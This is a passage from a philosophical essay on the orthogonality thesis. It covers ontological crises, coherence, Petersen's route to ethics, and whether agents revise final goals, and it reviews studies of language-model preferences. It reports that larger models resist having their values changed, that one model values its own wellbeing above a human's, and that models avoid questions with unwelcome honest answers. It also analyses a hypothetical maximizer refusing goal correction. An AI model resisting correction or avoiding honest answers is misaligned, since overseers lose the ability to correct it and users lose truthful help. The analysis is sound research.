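Taylor relies more on logical induction, an algorithm for reasoning about mathematics with limited computing power. It runs a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. The market prices serve as probabilities. Different versions of the algorithm can settle on different prices for statements that nobody can prove or disprove, but even these prices change over time as they become consistent with the prices of other statements. Taylor suggests adding a symbol for utility to the statements that the programs bet on. The algorithm's judgements about what is valuable would then change as it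 reasoned, and no part of it would hold the original values fixed.

This is a good reason to doubt that every capable mind separates beliefs from values, but it doesn't show that none could. A designer might keep the utility function outside the market. Taylor would reply that designs with a simple separation tend to fail when they get enough computing power, because some subprocess with its own aims takes over. That worry comes mostly from theoretical designs, and she accepts that someone may still find a separation that works.

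Even if Taylor is right about how values change, her conclusion counts mainly against the strong form of orthogonality, which says that an arbitrary goal brings no extra difficulties. An ontological crisis can occur only when an agent changes its ontology, so a mind that already had a mature physics, and whose goal described paperclips in terms of that physics, would not have one. Taylor does suggest that some values may not fit a realistic ontology at all, but a goal about bent pieces of steel seems to fit well enough. In the terms of the third premise, ontological change may destabilize the goal of making paperclips but doesn't exclude it.

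### Translating a goal

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, draws the stronger conclusion that such crises broadly rule out paperclip maximizers. The obvious reply is that a maximizer can translate its goal into the nearest equivalent under its new beliefs.

People seldom face the problem as Dai's robot does. According to *Ontological crisis in humans*, they keep their everyday picture of the world and turn to physics when it helps them predict something. One commenter on the essay remarks that learning that apples are made of atoms hasn't made them any harder to eat. A maximizer could similarly use a coarse model to recognize paperclips and a fine one to work out how to make them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes something close to this for artificial agents. Designers would write specifications for the objects that matter, and the agent would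 search its learned model for whatever met those specifications.

A paperclip maximizer that expects to change its ontology also has a reason to arrange the translation beforehand, since a future self with no usable goal would make fewer paperclips. De Blanc suggests that programmers could do this for the agent by defining its utility function in one ontology and using a procedure to extend it to many others before switching the agent on. The translation rule would then be part of the goal from the start, and when the agent adopted a new model, it would only need to determine which part of the rule to apply.

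Someone still has to choose the rule for translating an old goal to fit new beliefs, and more than one rule would work. This could be an obstacle for humans. Dai observes that many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled way of translating their values. If no way is principled enough, he thinks their feelings of nihilism may be legitimate. But a paperclip maximizer needn't share this dislike. If two definitions of "paperclip" fit its old goal equally well, it can pick one at random and continue making paperclips.

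### Which goals are vulnerable

A commenter on Dai's essay thinks that finding out something isn't real is far harder to deal with than finding out it isn't fundamental. God and the soul may turn out not to be real, but discoveries in physics are unlikely to show that warmth, coins and paperclips don't exist, even though they aren't fundamental.

Even a precisely defined goal can lose its meaning when the things it refers to are not fundamental. *Ontology identification* describes a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so its model treats carbon atoms as basic. Later the machine learns that carbon atoms have parts, and that some have six neutrons while others have seven or eight. A sensible specification would count all of them as carbon, but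 under a utility function defined only in terms of the old basic element, the amount of diamond would be zero.

Some goals depend on a distinction that becomes less clear as the agent learns more. Ngo gives the example of a person who values not betting and then realizes that every act with an uncertain outcome is a kind of bet. A commenter objects that gambling is still clearly different from buying groceries. That difference is enough for someone who wants to stay out of casinos, but an agent that wanted to minimize the total number of bets ever made would need an exact boundary, which the everyday difference wouldn't provide.

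A paperclip maximizer has a similar problem because it will look for whatever counts as a paperclip and takes the least material to make. A paperclip a tenth as long as usual, with wire a tenth as thick, takes a thousandth of the steel. If it counts, the maximizer can make a thousand times as many, and then it has to decide whether still smaller ones count. An office manager never needs to know whether a loop of metal a few hundred atoms long is a paperclip, but the answer could determine nearly everything a powerful maximizer makes. So the goal is likely to survive changes in the maximizer's beliefs about physics, but what it leads the maximizer to make may depend on choices that its designers never considered.

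### Whether the changes have a moral direction

Learning the truth can remove terrible goals, but also good ones. A man who wants to rid his village of witches has nobody left to persecute once he realizes there are no witches. Similarly, somebody who devotes her life to saving souls may stop caring for strangers when she stops believing in souls. Arbital suggests that Christian beliefs about the equality of souls helped bring about opposition to slavery. If those beliefs are false, a moral improvement depended partly on a mistake. People who give up the theology can still oppose slavery, but the discovery that there are no souls doesn't require them to.

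Humane goals may be even more likely to lose their meaning than the goal of making paperclips, because a wire of a certain shape is much easier to identify in a new theory of physics than a happy life is. To care about people, an agent has to identify persons, pleasure and pain in its model of the world, and Dai points out that nobody knows how to define these in terms of particles. Ngo raises the possibility that happiness would not make much sense as a concept to someone who understood minds completely.

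Taylor says that her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be morally good. She guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off" from complete convergence, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures. In a comment on her essay, Dai replies that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of these are values that humans have or should have, then aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever. A paperclip maximizer that repeatedly corrected its idea of a paperclip might end up with a goal that nobody would recognize, such as filling space with microscopic loops of some other metal. Its discoveries about wire, metal and atoms would have changed its goal without giving it a reason to care about anyone who needed the space.

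## Whether coherence excludes any goals

The second premise of the argument against orthogonality commits an intelligent agent to coherence as well as to truth. Coherence excludes any final goal that conflicts with itself. For example, someone who wants her garden to be both the largest and the smallest in the street can't have what she wants, however much she learns about gardens. Critics of the paperclip maximizer need coherence to exclude much more than goals like this.

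How many goals coherence excludes depends on what "coherence" means. Decision theorists use the word for fairly undemanding conditions on preferences. Some moral philosophers think an agent with a fully coherent plan for acting in the world would already be ethical.

### The axioms of expected utility

A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences meet certain conditions. The standard conditions are four axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. An agent that ranks worlds by their number of paperclips, and gambles by the expected number, satisfies all four as long as the numbers are finite.

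| Axiom | What it requires | Why the paperclip ranking satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal |
| Transitivity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 300 is more than 100, 100 is more than 0, and 300 is more than 0 |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A one-in-three chance of 300 paperclips, and otherwise none, is as good as 100 for certain |
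| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change which the agent prefers | Half of 300 is more than half of 100, whatever the other half of the gamble contains |

Nothing in the last column depends on what a paperclip is, so an agent that ranked worlds by the number of staples or happy children in them would pass for the same reasons.

The axioms exclude some patterns of preference. Suppose an agent prefers steel paperclips to brass ones, brass to plastic, and plastic to steel, and will pay a cent for each improvement. If it starts with a steel paperclip, a trader can swap that for a plastic one, then a brass one, then the original steel one, leaving the agent three cents poorer with the same paperclip. The agent can escape by reversing any one of the three preferences, and transitivity doesn't determine which one. An agent that only wants as many paperclips as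 possible can't be exploited this way, because its preferences don't form a cycle.

Any coherent set of preferences also remains coherent when reversed. If one agent prefers A to B and B to C, an agent with the reverse preferences prefers C to B and B to A, and its preferences are just as transitive. The reversed preferences satisfy the other three axioms too. So if the axioms permit an agent that wants as little suffering in the world as possible, they also permit one that wants as much as possible.

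The philosopher Allan Gibbard described such an agent in a 1999 reply to Korsgaard. As Petersen (2016) reports in *Superintelligence as superethical*, Gibbard thought a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering. This Caligula would plan for decades, refuse a small cruelty if it prevented a larger one, and accept his own agony if it increased total suffering. Korsgaard belongs to the Kantian tradition, which holds that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world is thereby ethical. Gibbard's Caligula has a consistent policy, so to show that he contradicts himself, a Kantian needs an argument that caring about anything commits him to other people's reasons. Korsgaard's arguments for that have the weaknesses described earlier.

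### Hortense and her Tuesdays

Indifference to future Tuesdays seems a better candidate for a goal that coherence excludes. Parfit imagined a man with this indifference who has no false beliefs and who, when Tuesday arrives, cares about his pain in the normal way. If Parfit was right that the man's preference is irrational, making paperclips even if that meant destroying every sentient creature might be irrational too. Bostrom replied that even an irrational man could be an excellent planner.

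Petersen answers that the man fails by Bostrom's own standard. Bostrom thinks an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals, and this man's goals seem to change twice a week. Petersen takes the details from Sharon Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where the agent is a woman called Hortense, whom Street describes as "a person at war with herself". Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, although her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan.

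Suppose the anaesthetic costs $100 and the surgeon charges $40 for a late cancellation. A short-sighted Hortense books the cheap operation, cancels it on Tuesday, and books it again on Wednesday for the following week. After three weeks she has spent $120 and still needs the operation. A far-sighted Hortense foresees the cancellation, so she hires thugs if she can find reliable ones for less than $100, and otherwise pays for the anaesthetic. Street points out that she may well choose the anaesthetic just to avoid the fuss, in which case she behaves as we would, though for a different reason.

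Bostrom is right that Hortense can plan superbly on any given day, and Petersen is right that her plans don't add up to a coherent week. But her plans conflict because her preferences change, not because of what she prefers. Suppose a donor wants to fund a hospital on six days of the week and a museum on Tuesdays. Each Tuesday he cancels the transfer he arranged on Monday and pays a fee, as Hortense does, although neither cause is odd. A drug that made Hortense as indifferent to pain on Tuesdays as she is beforehand would end the conflict, and on six days out of seven she would want to take it. Her interest in coherence over time therefore gives her a reason to keep her indifference through Tuesday rather than lose it.

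Hortense's goal changes over time, even though "avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays" describes it every day, because "future" refers to different days as time passes. Similarly, two egoists who both want "my own pleasure" can fight over the last cake, because "my" refers to a different person for each of them. The goal of making paperclips contains no such word, so a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing on Monday and on Tuesday.

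Street also described Indy, who is coherently indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. An odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, and every Tuesday he feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk. He is calm both before and during Tuesday operations. Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. His preferences may be tracking a difference in the experience. Petersen agrees, and concludes that Indy just wants to avoid the distress that pain usually causes.

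Chappell proposes a purer case, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preferences refer to Tuesday itself. He has to choose between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The first will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, and may also make him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. The second will make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the Tuesday session, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

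Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as ever, and many people will agree. But the man in Chappell's pure case isn't incoherent. His utility falls the more he suffers on days other than Tuesday, and suffering on Tuesdays doesn't affect it. That is a valid utility function, and it stays the same all week. If the man is irrational, it is because he breaks some rule other than coherence.

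### Where coherence ends

Procedural principles of rationality concern how an agent's wants fit together, and substantive ones concern what the agent should want. The philosopher Michael Smith discussed Parfit's example in 2009 and concluded, in a passage Petersen quotes, that there isn't "a clear distinction to be drawn" between theories with only procedural principles and theories that also have substantive ones.

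A rule against treating like cases differently shows why the line is hard to draw. It seems procedural because it doesn't mention pain or paperclips, but it counts against the man in Chappell's pure case only if pain on Tuesday and the same pain on Wednesday are like cases, and he thinks they aren't. Even transitivity has this problem. The agent that paid three cents to get its steel paperclip back could insist that a steel paperclip it has just bought is different from one it has always owned. If such distinctions are allowed, its preferences aren't circular, so we can call it incoherent only if we assume that the distinction doesn't matter.

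A critic of orthogonality could try to use this against the maximizer. She might ask why a paperclip should be worth everything and a staple nothing. The maximizer can point to the shape of the wire. She may be right to reply that shape isn't important enough to justify the difference, but she is then claiming that some things are worth caring about and others aren't. She would need to defend that claim, and calling it a requirement of coherence doesn't defend it. Her objection also wouldn't work against Caligula, who can treat all suffering alike.

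### Petersen's route from paperclips to ethics

Petersen makes the most ambitious attempt to derive ethical behaviour from coherence. He accepts that Caligula is possible, but argues that a superintelligence will have unusual beliefs about goals and its own identity, and that these beliefs, together with coherence, will lead it to take everyone's goals into account. He tries to rely mostly on principles that Bostrom accepts.

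Petersen starts by pointing out that the instruction to maximize paperclips is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples, C-clamps or simulated paperclips count, or whether a paperclip counts if it would snap on first use or if all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips too. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't help, because "like" could refer to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximizer is much less dangerous. He argues that nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine will have to learn them.

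This is convincing about programmers, but less so about machines. A neural network trained to recognize paperclips will give some answer for every object, including objects its designers never imagined. The machine could therefore have a definite goal even if its designers have only a vague idea of it. A machine that notices a gap in its goal could fill the gap at random, as it could when its picture of the world changes.

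Petersen next raises a difficulty, which he calls Hume's dilemma, for his own proposal. Learning requires a standard of correctness. An agent can learn that mining is a good instrumental goal by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. But if it revises its final goal of making paperclips because that goal fell short of some further standard, then meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If it had no such reason, the change was arbitrary and it learned nothing. Either way, it seems that no agent can learn a final goal.

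People seem to reason about what they ultimately want. Scrooge comes to value good company over money, and we think he has changed for the better. We could say that he always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new goal. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making vague ends more definite. The standard for doing so is overall coherence among the agent's beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal. Petersen thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips, a version that both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometres long would fail the standard, and so would one that required a material the machine knew didn't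 exist.

Those examples are persuasive because they involve contradictions or impossibilities. But "count the tiny ones" and "don't count the tiny ones" are each free of contradiction, so if coherence only excludes contradictions, the machine still has many versions of its goal to choose from. If coherence also includes a preference for paperclips that people can use, that preference is about the goal's content, and Hume's dilemma applies to it.

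To model this sort of learning, Petersen uses a proposal that Bostrom based on work by Daniel Dewey. The machine assigns each possible utility function a probability of being the right one and acts on the weighted average. For example, it might have enough steel for 1,000 ordinary paperclips or a million tiny loops, and be 70% confident that only usable paperclips count.

| | Only usable ones count (70%) | Tiny loops count too (30%) | Weighted average |
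|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 tiny loops | 0 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |

The machine will make the loops, although it thinks they probably don't count. We could prevent this by scaling each utility function so that its best result is worth 1. Ordinary paperclips then score about 0.7 and loops 0.3. Both methods are coherent, and somebody has to choose between them and supply what Bostrom calls the value criterion, which determines the probabilities. Petersen admits that this pushes most of the problem back a step. A fixed value criterion looks much like the background standard in Hume's dilemma.

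### From future selves to everyone

The ethical part of Petersen's argument begins with Hortense. He takes her case to suggest that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves, and that someone who expects to have fundamentally different goals next week arguably expects to be a different person. This is mostly theoretical for humans, but software can copy itself, swap memories and move between bodies, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent. Bostrom says that a population of such programs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons, and that we might do better to distinguish "teleological threads" within it by their final values.

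Philosophers including Parfit and Thomas Nagel tried to extend people's concern for their future selves into concern for others. The usual objection is that I later benefit from a sacrifice I make for my future self, but not from one I make for you. Petersen thinks software undermines this objection, which depends on a sharp line between me and you. A maximizer would see no real difference between a future self that pursued its goal and a separate descendant that did. He calls both "successors".

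This much seems right, but it doesn't bring the maximizer any closer to ethics. The maximizer welcomes a successor because the successor will make paperclips. If a perfect copy of it came to want staples instead, that copy would be a rival. Blurring the distinction between self and other therefore doesn't change the maximizer's preference for paperclips over staples, which is what it cares about.

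Petersen then adds his own argument that the maximizer, because it aims its successors at its goals, must see that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. It belongs to the same thread as they do, and learning what they wanted is at least highly relevant to learning what it wants. It can work out why people would want more paperclips and when they would stop wanting them, and will therefore settle on making useful paperclips.

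But the maximizer's reason for caring about its successors' goals doesn't apply to its designers' goals. It wants its successors to share its goal because that will affect how many paperclips there are. Deferring to its designers would have no such effect, unless they could still reward or punish it. A woman may fully understand that her parents had her so that somebody would inherit the bakery, and still coherently choose to become a dentist. The designers' intentions would matter to a machine whose goal was to make whatever they meant by "paperclip", because learning about them would be learning about its goal. But then the designers have given it a goal of deferring to them, which a coherent maximizer might lack.

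Petersen says that even deferring to its designers wouldn't make the machine ethical, because its designer might be a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. He replies that she too belongs to threads that connect her with other people, and that there is no fact about where one thread stops and another begins while everyone's goals are still being worked out. The machine will therefore have to look for the most coherent way to combine the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks that doing this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning", and compares it with Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

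This argument has two problems. First, a chain of connections can link the maximizer to everybody without giving it a reason to care about everybody, just as a chain of neighbours can link a farmer in Peru to one in Norway without making them neighbours. Second, if there is no fact about which goals belong to the maximizer's thread, it has no more reason to include them all than to include only those it started with.

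Combining everyone's goals might not be ethical either. Caligula's goal is included too, and coherence doesn't determine how much it counts. If each agent counts equally, a machine could outweigh the whole human race by making a trillion copies of itself. Petersen would presumably regard that as cheating, but he would need a principle of fairness to exclude it.

Petersen gives "about a 30% chance" that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, since his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. His conclusion lists five that he attributes to Bostrom and adds the claim about predecessors. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give a 30% chance that all are true. The claim about predecessors looks a good deal less likely than that.

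He also concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a machine with a simple goal that it doesn't have to learn. Perhaps somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and that goal would be enough for a superintelligence. He is inclined to doubt it, partly because a goal may get some of its content from the means an agent could use to achieve it, and a superintelligence would have very many. But if such a machine is possible, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". This concession matters a great deal because the orthogonality thesis requires only one coherent maximizer with a precise goal.

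### Preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how coherent the preferences of 23 language models are. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

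They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In the model they used, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have averages that differ by 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the language model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The more accurately the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences are.

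Larger models did better on nearly every measure. Random answers would produce circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. The largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. Their preferences between gambles also fit expected utility more closely. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

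The models often had preferences that no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which fits Bostrom's prediction about goal-content integrity, though the researchers did not find that models actively resisted such changes. But larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force.

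The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to GPT-4o's utility for saving N people from each group, then compared the curves. They did not directly ask it to exchange ten lives for one. On such curves, a modest preference can imply a large exchange rate. If a were 0.2 for two groups, a utility gap of 0.46 between equal numbers of people would give a rate of ten to one. If each utility had a variance of 0.5, that gap would mean choosing one group over the other about 68% of the time when the numbers are equal. That would be an objectionable bias, but not a settled policy of sacrificing ten people for one.

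The exchange rates also depend on what the model is doing when it is asked. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar questions to five models, sometimes on their own and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or Reddit post, or when it was asked the question on its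 own. It was also the most sensitive of the five models to context, while the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. So a model, rather like Hortense, can have few circular preferences within a context and still lack a single set of preferences across contexts.

In an August 2026 replication, *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Circular preferences among questions to answer became rarer as the models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of the trend came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and for a set of professional tasks it fell to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Mazeika and colleagues regard always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference,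 whereas Wang and colleagues count the resulting circles as incoherent. Neither experiment charged models for swapping, so neither shows whether a trader could exploit them. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence.

The models again preferred tasks that nobody had obviously trained them to prefer. They almost always passed over questions that people had really asked in favor of ones that invited the abstract musing they produce when left to write freely. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. If the models' preferences are becoming more coherent, that isn't making the models more helpful or honest.

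It is doubtful whether any of these preferences are final goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models made coherent choices, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-back answers. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better. The models also registered the sponsor's offer, since their work got worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. If a person said she cared far more about one charity than another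 but worked no harder for it, we would wonder how much she cared. The models may likewise have coherent opinions about outcomes without being motivated by them.

The most relevant result for the orthogonality thesis comes from an attempt to change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it picked its own favourite in open questions fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. The model could swap some of its preferences for others and still act on its preferences nearly as often as before. It was a small model and its new preferences were those of ordinary people, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would work for a goal like making paperclips. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have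 more similar preferences. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text, though a critic might take it as a sign that intelligence makes certain goals more likely.

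## Whether self-correction extends to final goals

A paperclip maximizer can be perfectly coherent and want paperclips, but it could still ask whether it should go on wanting them. A good thinker can question any assumption she relies on, including ones she has never doubted. If a final goal is an assumption, a good enough thinker can question that too. Critics of the orthogonality thesis add that a mind that cares about getting things right will eventually question its final goals, and will give up any that don't survive the examination.

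An agent might be able to question a goal without ever doing so, and it could question a goal and still keep it. Most of the disagreement is about why an agent would ever give up its goal.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon turn the argument into a dilemma for people who think AI threatens human survival. The standard case claims that superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims only if "intelligence" means something different in each, but then the two claims together don't show that AI threatens human survival.

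People who predict superintelligence usually describe it as more of what humans have. Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this kind of intelligence general intelligence, and humans who have it can think about their goals. When the people who predict superintelligence defend orthogonality, they use the thin conception, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

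Suppose both claims concern general intelligence. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this and stop, so it seems a superintelligence could too. To deny this, a defender of orthogonality would have to say that a superintelligence can't reflect on its goals, that it can but won't, that it reflects on them but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the revision. Müller and Cannon think human experience counts against all four options.

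Suppose both claims are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the board. A dangerous program would also have to consider power stations, programmers and its own off switch. Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, and a general, who keeps asking what problem the army faces and may give up a battle to win the war. They think that if a program can look beyond the board as a general looks beyond a single battle, it would be arbitrary to suppose that it would not also question its goal.

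The example of the general better supports their opponents. She gives up the battle to win the war, so she changes her means but keeps her end. To show the ability they have in mind, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning. The distinction between asking how to reach a goal and asking whether to have it isn't arbitrary either, because answers about means change what an instrumental reasoner does, while answers about the worth of its goal may not.

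Häggström replies that the case for risk needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, at every step. A machine with enough of it can turn the world into paperclips. He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be "accessible" to a machine: the machine might be able to consider it, or able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing all humans is bad. Whether it could conclude so depends on whether the claim is true, since greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", killing all humans isn't bad, and a clever program won't think it is.

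Müller and Cannon would presumably deny that "bad" means any such thing, and Häggström admits that his reply fails if there are moral truths that move anyone who knows them. But assessing the charge of equivocation doesn't require knowing whether such truths exist. A system can have the general ability to reflect on its goals and still keep them, so orthogonality could hold for general intelligence too. Müller and Cannon also concede that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, which is most of what people who worry about the paperclip maximizer want to establish.

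### Goals as ideas

The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), gives a deeper reason to expect goals to change. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticize their guesses, and that nobody can specify in advance which ideas a thinker will need. He writes that "objectives are ideas like any others", and a thinker invents and improves them along with the rest.

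He contrasts this with chess programs. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved them by increasingly confining their search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game, or refuse to play. On this view, a machine that couldn't question the aim of making paperclips would be like a chess program. It might be very good at solving the problem its designers had set, but it wouldn't be a general intelligence.

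Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), argues that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world in two ways. First, the agent's beliefs determine what the goal means to it, which is the source of ontological crises. He thinks even technical definitions can't prevent these crises. For example, defining a metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second presupposes a theory of physics that might turn out to be wrong.

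The other question is whether the agent considers the goal valid. Totschnig thinks a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves. A goal that served no value would be "irrelevant and moot". A machine programmed to make paperclips would therefore look for the value in making them and, if it found none, adopt a goal it did consider valid. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but also that we can't rely on a superintelligent machine to keep serving humanity just because somebody programmed it to.

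Totschnig's premise that a goal needs a value behind it is true of instrumental goals, but an agent doesn't pursue a final goal for the sake of anything else. If every value also needed another behind it, the series would never end. If the series ends in something the agent wants for its own sake, that thing could be paperclips. Totschnig could reply that it has to end in something valuable, not just wanted, and that an intelligent agent would know the difference. Even so, knowing that nothing justifies a want doesn't always remove it. The parents Frankfurt describes love their children even though they know the children have no special merit.

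The computer scientist Louise Dennis, in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), agrees with Totschnig that a superintelligence with so rigid an idea of its goal is hard to imagine, but she doubts that this shows one couldn't exist. She also describes a machine that makes paperclips because they serve humanity, and starts making something else when it judges that there are enough. Most people would call such a machine autonomous, although its higher goal of serving humanity never changes. A chess player who stops trying to win and plays for an interesting position may be similar, if she was playing for enjoyment all along.

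### How a maximizer judges a change of goal

Goal-content integrity is the main reason to expect a paperclip maximizer to keep its goal. The maximizer has to judge any change to its goal by its current standard, which is the number of paperclips.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has enough steel to make 1,000 paperclips a year for ten years. An engineer proposes that it should want staples instead, because the same steel would make 5,000 staples a year. Accepting would mean 50,000 more staples but 10,000 fewer paperclips than if it kept its goal. The maximizer declines because it compares the two outcomes only by the number of paperclips.

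Suppose the engineer then argues that staples are more worth wanting, and the maximizer becomes 99% sure that this is true. It declines again, because accepting the argument doesn't change the expected number of paperclips, which is 10,000 if it keeps its goal and 0 if it changes.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged "a bit of circularity" in this answer. It assumes that a machine can have the plain, stable goal of making paperclips, and critics deny that an intelligent machine can. The answer shows that a machine of either kind would be following its own goal consistently,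 but not which kind an intelligent machine would be.

In Dung's terms, the engineer's argument draws on the maximizer's ability to reconsider its goal but gives the maximizer no motive to change that goal. Dung then has to explain why humans, who presumably also judge changes by what they currently want, so often seem to change their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. Otherwise, he says, humans and machines may differ in this respect.

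The suggestion about drives is doubtful, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause that seems to matter to them in its own right. A more plausible explanation, which Totschnig attributes to defenders of stable goals, is that people have many goals with no fixed order of importance. An activist who leaves politics to look after her family probably loved her family before. She put one goal ahead of another, and judged the change by something she already cared about.

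This explanation covers many cases, but perhaps not all. A person may come to care about a stranger's suffering, or about music, when nothing she wanted before seems to have given her a reason to. We could always suppose she had a broader goal from the start, such as living well, but her behaviour would be the same if her final goals had really changed. Human experience therefore suggests that intelligent beings can acquire new final goals, but it doesn't show that intelligence causes this.

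### Three ways of evaluating the future

The maximizer declined the engineer's proposal because it judged the future by its present goal and foresaw that wanting staples would lead it to make staples. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent does only one of these things, or neither.

Each action in this model consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can choose any utility function at any time, which makes changing itself easier than it would be for a real agent. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent prefers utility sooner, so it multiplies the utility of each later step by a further factor of γ, which is less than 1.

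Let uₜ be the agent's present utility function and uₜ₊₁ the next one. Let π be its present policy, or rule for choosing actions, and πₜ₊₁ the next one. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action:

- a hedonistic agent uses E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)];
- an ignorant agent uses E[uₜ + γV(π)];
- a realistic agent uses E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)].

E is the expected value, and V is the value of the rest of the future, which each agent calculates differently. The hedonistic agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have then, while the other two always use their current one. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep following its current policy, and only the realistic agent accounts for the new policy that a change would bring.

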